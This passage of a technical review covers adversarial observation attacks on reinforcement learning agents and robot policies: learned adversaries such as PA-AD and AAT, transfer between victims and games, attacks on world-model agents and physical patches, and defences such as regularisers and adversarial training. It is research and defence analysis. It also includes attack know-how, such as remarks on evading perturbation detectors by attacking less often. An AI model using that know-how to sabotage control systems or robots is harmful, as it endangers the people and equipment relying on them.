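Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) had already avoided this problem in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* by using the victim's gradients. Their adversary is a network g that receives the same images x as the victim and outputs a perturbation, which its final layer scales down to the permitted size. They treat g and the victim together, $Q(x+g(x))$, as a new DQN and train it in the usual way, but update only g. The adversary therefore explores among Pong's six joystick actions, and the gradients that flow back through the victim indicate how to change each pixel. Once g is trained, an attack needs only one pass through g and no gradients.

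The attacker can choose any reward for this training. Tretschk and colleagues gave 1 point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent returned it. They attacked eight DQN agents, three published by OpenAI and five of their own. Over 40,000 frames, the unattacked victims earned more than 100 points by the normal rules and hit the centre about 100 times by accident. Under attack, they hit it about as often as DQN agents trained from scratch to do so.

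Tretschk and colleagues limited each perturbation to an L2 size of 28,224ε. They set ε to $10^{-4}$, which gives a limit of 2.82, or about four of the 255 brightness levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The perturbations were visible but, in their judgment, wouldn't hinder a human player. With larger limits, results varied much more, perhaps because training became unstable.

The researchers also compared g with an attack built from two separate parts. A DQN trained to hit the centre chose the action, and the fast gradient sign method tried to make the victim take it. The researchers' own five victims took the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the two-part attack did about as well as g. The three OpenAI victims took it only 49% to 61% of the time, and g did better. Separate planning is good enough when the perturbations reliably cause the planned action. When they often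 fail, training the planner and the perturbations together helps, because the planner can then avoid actions that the victim won't take. This evidence comes from one game and one adversarial goal.

### A director and an actor

PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the method in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, has two separate parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action probabilities should change. An "actor", which isn't trained, searches for a perturbation that changes them that way. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's reward after the perturbation, so it learns to avoid choosing changes that the actor can't produce.

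For a stochastic victim, the director outputs a direction d, with one number per action and a sum of zero. The actor then solves

$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|\qquad\text{with }\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\text{ pointing along }d .$$

Suppose the victim's probabilities for up, down and stay are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the director chooses to shift probability from "up" to "down". The actor then searches for the permitted image that shifts the most probability in that direction, which might change the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. For a deterministic victim, the director specifies a target action, as the antagonist does. For continuous actions, the actor brings the victim's output as close as it can to the director's target.

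In Pong, the director chooses at most six numbers instead of 28,224. The researchers prove that the best director, working with the actor, is still an optimal adversary. The proof relies on the fact that at least one optimal attack always pushes the victim's policy as far as ε allows in some direction, so the director only needs to search over directions.

The result assumes a fixed victim whose network the attacker knows, a finite set of states and actions, an actor that always finds the best perturbation, and a director that has learned the best possible policy. The last three assumptions don't hold exactly in the experiments, because images and joint angles don't form a small finite set, the actor only approximates its search, and the director trains for a limited time. A better attack might therefore do more damage than PA-AD did.

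The next table gives average returns from the researchers' tests, where ε is the maximum L∞ size of a perturbation. The myopic column gives the return under the strongest of several attacks that don't plan ahead. Ant is a four-legged MuJoCo robot.

| Victim and task | ε | No attack | Best myopic attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
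| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| PPO, Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD, so the abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks is slightly too strong. Both methods find the optimal attack in theory, so PA-AD's training must have failed to find it there.

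The benefit of planning depends on the task. PA-AD reduced the Road Runner agent's score to zero, while the best myopic attack left it with 5,765 points. On Seaquest with DQN and Pong with A2C, PA-AD's lead over the best myopic attack is far smaller than the spread in scores between episodes.

The Atari perturbations are also very small. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so an ε of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of a level. In 11 of the 13 Atari tests, ε was below half a level, so rounding the attacked image to whole levels would remove the perturbation, as with the faint perturbations of Huang and colleagues.

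### A deceptive policy, and a generator of images

A perturbed victim behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with a different policy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* builds its attack on this equivalence. The attacker trains a deceptive policy to collect as little reward as possible, then makes the victim imitate it.

The first stage is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with few actions and no pixels. But it ends before the attacker crafts any perturbation, so the deceptive policy can't learn which actions perturbations will fail to induce in the victim. The rival attack by Tretschk and colleagues has the same weakness. When He and colleagues reran the two-stage attack on continuous control tasks, it often failed to make victims imitate the deceptive policy, which they attributed to the difference in structure between the two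 policies.

A deceptive policy can have a goal other than minimising the victim's return. For example, RAT (2025) steers victims towards behaviours that the attacker chooses, which extends the idea behind the centre shots in Pong.

AdvRL-GAN, which Yu and Sun introduced in 2022, shrinks the adversary's choice in another way. It uses a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images. According to He and colleagues, the adversary learns through reinforcement learning to perturb the generator's hidden representation instead of individual pixels. The resulting images look natural even when many pixel values differ from the original, so pixel distance is a poor measure of how noticeable the changes are. However, He and colleagues also note that such generators can produce garbled images.

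### Perturbations that depend on the past

These adversaries choose each perturbation from the victim's current input. He et al. argue that this makes successive perturbations poorly coordinated, so their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) also uses earlier states, actions and perturbations. It processes this history over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps and combines the results.

AAT learns from recordings, not from its own trial and error. The researchers first attack the victim with four simpler methods and with random noise, and record 40,000 episodes. They then train AAT to produce small perturbations $\delta_t$ that make the victim π take the action $a_t$ they want, by minimising

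$$\big(\pi(s_t+\delta_t)-a_t\big)^2+\|\delta_t\|_2 .$$

Imitation alone would make AAT about as good as the attacks it copies, including the bad ones. So the researchers also estimate each perturbation's advantage A, meaning how much better it served the attack than was typical in that situation. Such estimates can be far too high for situations that rarely occur in the recordings. To limit the harm, they replace A with a weighted advantage:

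$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|} .$$

If λ is 1, advantages of 0.1, 1 and 10 become about 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91, which preserves their order but prevents any single estimate from dominating. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage achievable in the current state, and AAT generates a perturbation to match that prediction.

He and colleagues present a theorem that the weighted advantage guarantees better performance. But one of the theorem's conditions is that the weighted estimates are at least as accurate as the original ones, which is most of what needs proving. This condition can easily fail. If the true advantage is 10 and the original estimate is correct, weighting it with λ = 1 introduces an error of about 9.

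The experiments give the weighting modest support. In Breakout, it lowered the average score of four victims under attack from 8.4 to 6.9 when the attacker had access to the victim's network, and from 32.9 to 22.8 when it didn't. The recordings matter far more, because the weighting can only pick out good perturbations that they already contain. In Seaquest, AAT trained only on random attacks lowered a DQN agent's score from 2,385 to 2,326, while AAT trained on recordings of moderately successful attacks lowered it to 367.

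Zhang and colleagues proved that if the victim has no memory and the adversary sees the full state, the best adversary needs only the current state. Memory can't improve on that optimum unless something else depends on the past, such as the number of attacks left. But memory could still help in practice, because four screen images don't reveal everything about a game and because an imperfectly trained adversary may find a good attack more easily when it can see what it did before.

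Memory seems to matter for this attack. On Hopper, with a victim trained by D4PG (a relative of DDPG), AAT lowered the return to 118 with windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, but only to 583 with three windows of 5 steps and to 630 with windows of 2, 4 and 8.

### How strong is the Transformer's attack?

In the Atari tests, each AAT perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 1.5. The victims were DQN, A3C, PPO and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO). In the black-box tests, the attackers recorded and trained on substitute agents with different algorithms and network designs, then attacked the victims. Without an attack, the four victims averaged about 395 points in Breakout, 20.6 in Pong and 3,719 in Chopper Command. The next table shows their average scores under attack.

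| Attack | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box | Chopper Command, white-box | Chopper Command, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, every step | 36 | 124 | −20.2 | 19.7 | 452 | 2,181 |
| PA-AD | 53 | 109 | −15.2 | −12.3 | 872 | 1,282 |
| Two-stage deceptive policy | 20 | 60 | −16.0 | −11.0 | 975 | 1,579 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 28 | 45 | −15.5 | −12.9 | 1,370 | 1,875 |
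| AAT | 7 | 23 | −20.4 | −18.0 | 415 | 611 |

In the white-box setting, the fast gradient sign method, which doesn't plan, almost matches AAT in two of the three games and beats PA-AD in all three. In the PA-AD paper's own tests, however, PA-AD did much better than a similar myopic attack in most games.

Perturbation size probably explains much of this. With the usual Atari input, PA-AD's limit of 0.0002 in Pong allows an L2 size of at most 0.034, about 45 times less than AAT's limit. Judging by the sample images from He and colleagues, the rival attacks they ran made even larger changes than AAT. Planning helps more when ε is small, because large changes let even a crude attack bring the Pong score close to its minimum of −21, leaving little room for improvement.

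AAT's advantage is clearest in the black-box setting. In Pong, perturbations built on a substitute with the fast gradient sign method barely affected the real victims, while AAT made them lose almost every point. AAT also did the most damage on average in the other two games.

The black-box results for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders are unreliable. For most victims and attacks, they match the white-box averages to the second decimal place, even though attacks built on substitute models are normally weaker. Another table in the same paper gives different black-box results. For the DQN agent in Qbert under AAT's attack, one table lists a score of 51 and the other lists 599.

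He and colleagues say that AAT outperforms earlier reward-based attacks by approximately 3%, but they don't show how they calculated this, and no single percentage describes the margin well. Their figure is close to the 3.4-percentage-point difference in white-box Breakout, where AAT removes 98.3% of the victims' average score and the two-stage attack removes 94.8%. But the scores that remain are 7 and 20, so AAT leaves the victims with about a third as many points. In Chopper Command, AAT leads PA-AD, the strongest reward-based rival there, by 12 percentage points in the white-box setting and 18 in the black-box setting.

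AAT also isn't the strongest attack in every comparison. In white-box Seaquest, PA-AD left the A3C agent with 17.6 points, while AAT left it with 20.2. In white-box Qbert, the two-stage attack did slightly better than AAT against the DQN agent.

The researchers also attacked D4PG agents on five simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with the same L2 limit of 1.5. Returns ranged from 6 on Humanoid to 119 on Hopper under the white-box attack, and from 28 to 138 under the black-box attack. Their tables don't list the unattacked returns, so the size of the drop is unclear. Replacing the three windows with ordinary attention weakened the white-box attack in all ten combinations of task and victim, and the black-box attack in eight.

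He and colleagues tested attacks with a limit of 2.0 in Google's football simulator, where the unattacked DQN and PPO agents had expected returns of 7.12 and 7.88. They show the drop under attack only in charts, but they report that fast gradient attacks often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent, which ended the victim's chance to score and also helped the other team score.

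AAT may also be fast, because it needs no search during the attack. One table reports that it generates a perturbation in 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 to 9.6 for the paper's version of the fast gradient sign method. But another table lists 125 milliseconds for AAT's usual windows on Hopper, so its speed is uncertain.

### What attacking every step costs

In a state-adversarial decision process, the true state is normally one of the observations the adversary may show, so the adversary can leave the victim alone. It has no incentive to do so, however, because an extra attack carries no penalty. PA-AD's score of −21 in Pong therefore comes from an attacker that could perturb every observation in the game. The antagonist attacks at only three steps per life cycle but has no stated limit on perturbation size, so the two results are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would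 give both attacks the same perturbation limit ε and the same number of attack steps N.

The number of attack steps matters partly because of detectors. He et al. tested two detectors in three Atari games, using 1,000 observations attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 1,000 attacked with AAT. The detectors caught 77% to 87% of the FGSM observations and 35% to 47% of the AAT observations. They conclude that AAT can effectively evade detection.

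That is true of a single observation but not of a whole episode. If a detector has an independent 35% chance of catching each attacked observation, an attacker who perturbs three observations goes unnoticed 27% of the time. An attacker who perturbs ten goes unnoticed about 1% of the time, and AAT perturbs every observation for hundreds of steps. Successive frames look alike, so the chances aren't independent, and the reported rates don't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. But an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably gain more from attacking less often than from making each perturbation subtler.

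## What carries over between victims, games and control tasks?

Researchers often call an attack "general" or "transferable", but those words can refer to four different claims:

- The same method works on many tasks, if the attacker trains a new adversary for each one.
- A perturbation computed on one victim also fools another victim that does the same task.
- A trained adversary works on a new victim without further training.
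- A trained adversary works on a new task without further training.

An attacker who can reuse the adversary itself could train it once and then attack a system that they can't practise on. If only the method carries over, they need a simulator and perhaps millions of training steps for every target.

### Retraining the method on each task

There is plenty of evidence that attack methods work on many tasks after retraining. For example, the antagonist and PA-AD both worked on Atari games and MuJoCo tasks.

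*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) includes tests of attacks on agents that had already trained against a learned adversary. PA-AD cut their average return from 3,291 to 1,232 on Hopper, from 3,842 to 1,224 on Walker2d and from 6,157 to 2,576 on HalfCheetah. SA-RL's effect varied more between robots. It cut the return by 46% on Hopper but by only 5% on Walker2d, a similar robot.

### Why Hopper falls to one attack step and HalfCheetah to five

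The antagonist's step counts on the MuJoCo tasks depend partly on each task's rules for ending an episode. In the standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Inverted Pendulum, the episode ends when the robot falls or the pole tips too far, while a HalfCheetah episode always runs for its full 1,000 steps.

The Hopper agent in the PA-AD tests earned 3,167 points without an attack. If it earns those points evenly over 1,000 steps and one wrong force topples the robot at step 200, it keeps about 630 points and loses 80% of its return. The HalfCheetah agent earned 7,117 points. If it loses 50 steps' worth of progress, or 5% of its return, with each stumble, the attacker would need to cause 16 stumbles to do the same relative damage. This is true even if the two robots are equally easy to trip.

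*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes the same effect. With the ending rule on, the return in Hopper and Ant is almost a linear function of episode length, so the researchers switched the rule off. Running the antagonist on Hopper with and without the rule would show how much of its low step count comes from the rule.

A real one-legged robot that falls over may not get up again, so the rule isn't arbitrary. But the low count partly measures how hard it is for the body to recover from errors, and a more robust policy could do little about that.

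HalfCheetah's higher count doesn't make its agents robust either. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) calls the environment "naturally robust" because ordinary agents withstood the maximal action difference attack up to ε = 0.075. But PA-AD, a stronger attack, pushed the return below zero at ε = 0.15, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also reports that a HalfCheetah agent trained without an adversary deteriorates significantly under strong attacks. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, which protects the agent when only a few steps are attacked but gives an attacker who perturbs every observation 1,000 steps in which to do damage.

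### Perturbations built on another victim

Huang and colleagues ran the first tests of whether a perturbation carries over between reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting points and kept up to three of the best. They computed fast gradient perturbations on one agent and added them to another agent's observations.

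The attack did the most damage when the attacker had the victim's network. It did less when the attacker used another agent trained with the same algorithm, and least when that agent was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, it significantly reduced scores in most games, especially at larger ε.

Perturbations with an L1 limit, which change a few pixels by large amounts, lost much less of their effect when transferred. For most games and algorithms, they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. This is likely because such a perturbation can look like a real object, such as the ball in Pong, which any competent agent reacts to. The effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on the weights of one particular network.

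These tests have two limits. The attacker still has to train a good agent for the same game, and the attack perturbs every observation, so a single failure matters little. If each perturbation has an even chance of working on the new victim, a uniform attack still causes wrong actions at about half of all steps. An attacker limited to three steps has only a one-in-eight chance that all three perturbations work, assuming the chances are independent. Transfer results for uniform attacks may therefore be too optimistic for sparse ones.

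### One perturbation for several games

Huang and colleagues tested transfer only within a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) also tested it between games. The attacker picks one random frame from one game, computes a small perturbation that changes the agent's action there, scales it to a fixed L2 size, and adds it to every frame of a different game.

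The size is small enough that random noise of the same size has little effect. The victims are double DQN agents (an improved version of DQN) for six Atari games. Korkmaz measures the damage as

$$\text{impact}=\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $S_{\text{worst}}$ is the score of an agent that takes the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the victim does as badly as that agent.

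Korkmaz computed the perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's method and with an elastic-net method, which adds an L1 penalty to concentrate the change on fewer pixels. The table gives the average impact over ten episodes. "Same game" means the perturbation came from one frame of a different episode of that game.

| Game | Random noise | Elastic net, same game | Elastic net, other game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, other game |
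|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

How well a perturbation carries over from one game to another depends heavily on how the attacker computes it. Perturbations from another game did far more damage than noise in all six games when computed with the elastic-net method, but no more damage than noise in three of them when computed with Carlini and Wagner's method. As in the tests by Huang and colleagues, changes concentrated on fewer pixels seem to carry over better.

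A simple model explains how one perturbation can work on many frames. Suppose the policy has a weight vector $w_a$ for each action and picks the action with the highest score $w_a\cdot s$. If the attacker adds $\varepsilon w_b$ to the state, the score of action b rises by $\varepsilon\|w_b\|^2$, and the score of every other action a changes by $\varepsilon\,w_a\cdot w_b$. If the weight vectors aren't too similar, so that $w_a\cdot w_b<\alpha\|w_b\|^2$ for some α below 1, then b gains more than $\varepsilon(1-\alpha)\|w_b\|^2$ on every other action. Once this gain exceeds the largest lead any action had over b in any state, the agent always picks b.

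Some of Korkmaz's results are consistent with this. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the player got stuck. In James Bond, the constant push towards one action kept the player from jumping far enough over obstacles. This constant push had an impact of 0.61. Using a new perturbation for every frame had an impact of 0.10, because the new perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions at different times.

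The model doesn't explain why the same perturbation would work in another game, where the weights differ. Korkmaz attributes this transfer to fragile features that the games share, meaning patterns that help an agent choose its action but that a tiny change can disrupt. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the result as a sign that trained policies have an approximately linear structure.

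The cause could also lie in the agents, which all process images in the same way and learn through closely related algorithms. This might give them similar weaknesses in any game. Korkmaz found the same pattern in other DQN variants and in DQN agents trained to resist perturbations, but those agents are also closely related. Random noise is also a lenient comparison because its effects largely cancel out. A structured but irrelevant pattern of the same size, such as a faint outline of an object, would be a stricter one.

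Korkmaz didn't train an adversary, and the attack perturbs every frame, so the results don't show whether an antagonist trained on Pong would choose good moments to attack or good target actions in Breakout.

### Trained attack models and new victims

A few experiments have tested trained adversaries on new victims, including Deep-Attack's transfer test and the black-box tests of He and colleagues' Transformer attack.

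*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with even less information. The victims are trained by safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. The attacker can't see the victim's parameters, gradients or value estimates, and can't test inputs on it. The attacker does have 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the environment, including the task's rewards. During the attack, it can read and alter the victim's observations.

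The attack has four parts:

1. The attacker trains its own agent $\hat\pi$ in the copied environment. In alternation, it trains a scoring network $\hat c$ to output −1 for states from the recordings and +1 for states that its own agent visits. High scores count as a cost for the agent.
2. The attacker uses the recordings to train a model f that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.
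3. At each step, the attacker searches for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that maximises $\hat c\big(f(o_t,\hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$.
4. The victim receives $o_t+\delta$. The attack works if the victim reacts roughly as $\hat\pi$ would.

The model f receives the clean observation $o_t$ because the perturbation doesn't change the real state. The scoring network learns only which states the recorded agent avoids. It is trained without "unsafe" labels, so the attacker relies on many of the avoided states being dangerous.

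Tests of the attack covered two simulated car tasks, two drone tasks and one road-driving map. The safety cost is the number of steps on which the victim breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. Without an attack, it averaged about one step or less per episode on every task. At the largest ε in the main tests, the average rose to 125 and 257 out of 300 steps for the cars, 55 and 256 for the drones, and 12 on the road map, where an episode can last 1,001 steps.

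The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and ε. But noise can also be very harmful. In one drone task with ε = 0.10, it caused about 129 unsafe steps, while the attack caused about 66.

The victim's return can stay nearly unchanged despite this damage. On the road map, it was 256.5 without an attack and never fell below 246.7 under attack, even as the car broke the speed limit more often. Training an antagonist to minimise the return would therefore do little to favour such an attack.

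Rules that end episodes early can also make an attack look weaker. In the drone task with the smaller rise, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the share of unsafe steps from 9% to 26%. But it also increased the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%, so the total number of unsafe steps eventually fell.

In these tests, the recordings came from the victim. Fan, Jiang and colleagues then used recordings of a different agent, trained independently on the same task. Over 33 combinations of agents, tasks and ε, the median safety cost was 1.03 times what it was with the victim's own recordings. The attacker therefore needs recordings of a safe agent, but not necessarily of the victim.

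However, the attack beat random noise in only 19 of the 33 combinations with the victim's own recordings, compared with 25 with another agent's. It worked with another agent's recordings on one car task but failed with the victims' own, apparently because safety violations were so rare there that the scoring network had little to learn from.

The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, driving it off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all five runs with random noise of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without an attack. The attacker changed the compressed description of the image that the robot's software passed to the policy, rather than tampering with the camera, which requires access to that software.

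This is good evidence that learned attack models can work on a new victim. But the attack perturbs every observation and still computes each perturbation by gradient search, so the result doesn't show whether learned timing carries over.

### No test of a trained adversary on a new task

Sun, He, Haroon and their colleagues report no tests of their trained adversaries on new tasks, and Fan, Jiang and colleagues state that they didn't test transfer across tasks. Other researchers may have tested it, but these studies provide no evidence on whether an adversary trained on one task works on another.

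An adversary trained on one task often can't run on another because the inputs and outputs differ. A Pong antagonist takes in images and outputs a joystick action, while a Hopper antagonist takes in 11 numbers and outputs forces. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have the same number of observation values and joints, so an antagonist for one would run on the other, but the numbers describe different bodies. Two Atari games with similar decisive moments, such as Pong and Breakout, would be a better first test of transfer. In both, the agent has to stop a ball with a paddle, so an adversary might be able to reuse some of its timing.

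### Agents that predict the future

Most victims studied so far use algorithms from 2013 to 2018. Newer agents often learn a world model, which compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The agent trains its policy on sequences the model predicts. It also carries its internal state from one step to the next, which gives it a memory that an attacker can corrupt.

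Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four such agents, all versions of the Dreamer algorithm, on 20 simulated control tasks. They used five white-box attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent, such as its policy, its value estimate or its internal state. They also varied the attack schedule on four of the tasks.

The table covers two of the agents. Each number is the score as a share of the maximum, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.12. The attack columns also average over the five methods.

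| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| First half | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every 2nd | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Every 4th | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every 6th | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The newer agents are clearly vulnerable when the attacker perturbs every frame, but perturbing every fourth frame did little more damage than noise. By contrast, the strategically-timed attack on Atari agents perturbed a quarter of the steps and matched an attack on every step. The difference might come from the timing, since attacks at a fixed interval don't depend on what is happening. It might also come from the agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that frequent clean frames help to correct the internal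 state. Testing the newer agents against an adversary that learns when to attack, with the same number of attacks, could separate these explanations.

Attacking the first half of an episode did more damage than attacking the second half, even though the number of attacked frames was the same. These tasks run for a fixed time, so episodes ending early can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to errors that stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. However, the effects also persist in the robot's body, because a robot that has lost its balance needs time to recover even if its memory is intact.

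On one task, moving a robot arm to a target, the researchers tested perturbations built on one agent against the other three. Perturbations built on Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other agents about 76% short of the maximum score on average, and those built on the original Dreamer left the others about 55% short. The four agents share most of their design, so this is an easier test than transfer to an unrelated kind of agent.

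### One patch against many robot policies

*ANNIE*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, attacks instruction-following robot models called vision-language-action models. These models mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and many never use reinforcement learning, so attacks on them are only indirect evidence about deep reinforcement learning.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a 25 cm square patch that lies on the tabletop under an object the robot has to move. They adjusted its colours to disrupt the internal signals of one policy, FastWAM, on ten long tasks. They then used the patch unchanged against four other policies and on three other families of tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over those three families, using the better-performing of their two patches on FastWAM.

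| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 69% | 40% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 96% | 43% |
| Cosmos Policy | 100% | 92% | 48% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | 93% | 63% |
| π0 | 96% | 87% | 32% |

In the last four rows, both the policy and the tasks are new, and the patch still does far more damage than a random one. But all the tasks share a simulator and similar scenes, so they differ from each other much less than Pong differs from Hopper.

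The attacker also needs some knowledge of each task. Over all four task families, the robot's success rates were 51% to 81% with the patch in the centre of the table and 26% to 50% with it beneath the correct object. In tasks with two objects, when the patch was beneath the second, the robot usually finished with the first and then failed. The attacker thus chooses what to disrupt by choosing where to put the patch, much as the antagonist chooses a target action. The patch has fixed colours and stays in place for the whole episode, so it is neither a trained adversary nor a sparse attack.

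### Damage that remains after the attack stops

A short attack is more dangerous if the victim can't recover afterwards. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this for OpenVLA-OFT. They let a digital patch disrupt the robot, removed it, and let the policy continue with clean images. They compared this with continuing after four other conditions, each with the same number of steps left:

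- no disturbance
- a random patch of the same size
- random errors in the robot's actions, as large as those the patch caused
- errors of that size that always pushed in one fixed direction

On a set of long tasks, the robot recovered in only 36% of episodes after the patch had influenced it for about two seconds. It recovered in 96% after the random patch, 90% after random action errors and 87% after errors in a fixed direction. The patch seems to have pushed the robot into situations that were particularly hard for it, since neither the size of the errors nor a constant direction explains most of the lasting damage. Wu and colleagues didn't identify what made those situations hard.

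Here too, the result depends partly on when episodes end. Every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. With more time, the robot might have finished the task in some of those episodes.

The same test could give a different result on reinforcement learning agents. A policy that learns from demonstrations sees mostly good behaviour, so it may have little practice at recovering from mistakes. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes many mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them. A short attack might therefore be less effective against it, at least in tasks where a single mistake doesn't end the episode.

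## How well do defences hold against learned adversaries?

A defender can train a policy whose output barely changes within the perturbation limit ε, train the agent against an adversary that learns alongside it, or detect and clean perturbed observations before the agent acts. Each defence reduces the damage from the kind of attack it was designed for, but much of the protection can disappear against a stronger adversary or a perturbation outside ε.

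### Keeping the policy steady within ε

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that an agent can't lose much return if no permitted perturbation changes its action probabilities much. Their defence adds the largest such change to the training loss as a penalty, called a regulariser:

$$\mathcal L_{RL}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\ \max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big).$$

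Here $\mathcal L_{RL}$ is the ordinary training loss, D measures the difference between two outputs of the policy, and κ is the penalty's weight. For a stochastic policy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy that outputs a single continuous action, D is based on the ordinary distance between the two actions. The DQN version, SA-DQN, instead penalises the network when a perturbation closes the gap between the best action's Q-value and another action's. Finding the worst $\tilde s$ exactly takes too much computation, so the researchers either search for it with noisy gradient steps or calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for every permitted input.

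Later methods keep this idea and add an estimate of long-term harm. WocaR learns to estimate how low the return could fall under attack, and gives the penalty more weight in states where the choice of action matters most. CAR-DQN trains the network to reduce its largest error in estimating Q-values instead of its average error.

Making an agent's actions less sensitive to perturbed observations isn't enough to make it choose a safer plan. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of a valley with two bridges, a short, narrow one and a longer, wide one. An agent with clear vision should take the short bridge, but in fog the wide one may be better. A regulariser makes the agent's steering on the narrow bridge less sensitive to fog, but the agent also needs to learn that fog is a reason to avoid that bridge.

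The protection also covers only perturbations within ε. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SA-DQN in Pong with simple image changes that Korkmaz had proposed. The agent scored −18 when the image was rotated by one degree, −20 when it was blurred, and −21, the worst possible score, when it was shifted slightly. None of these changes requires knowledge of the victim's network. They leave the image looking much the same, but they can change individual pixels at the edges of objects by far more than a typical ε.

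### Training against an adversary that learns too

Alternating training, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced, uses the attack itself to train the agent:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train an adversary to minimise its return.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the observations it perturbs.
3. Repeat, so that each learns to respond to the other's latest policy.

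The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its own worst adversary, $\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\nu,\pi)$, where ν is the adversary's policy and J is the agent's expected return. Unlike a regulariser, training on this objective can teach the agent to take the wide bridge, because the adversary lowers its return by making it fall off the narrow one.

The original adversary had almost no effect on Atari agents, so a later version uses PA-AD instead. *SAJA* (2025), a study of attacks on teams of agents, describes this version as training the agent on observations that PA-AD has perturbed.

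The table compares ordinary PPO agents, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, with agents trained against a learned adversary, from *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*. All scores under attack were measured against PA-AD. The comparison assumes that both papers used the same perturbation limits.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Adversary-trained, no attack | Adversary-trained, attacked |
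|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 160 | 3,291 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 804 | 3,842 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −356 | 6,157 | 2,576 |

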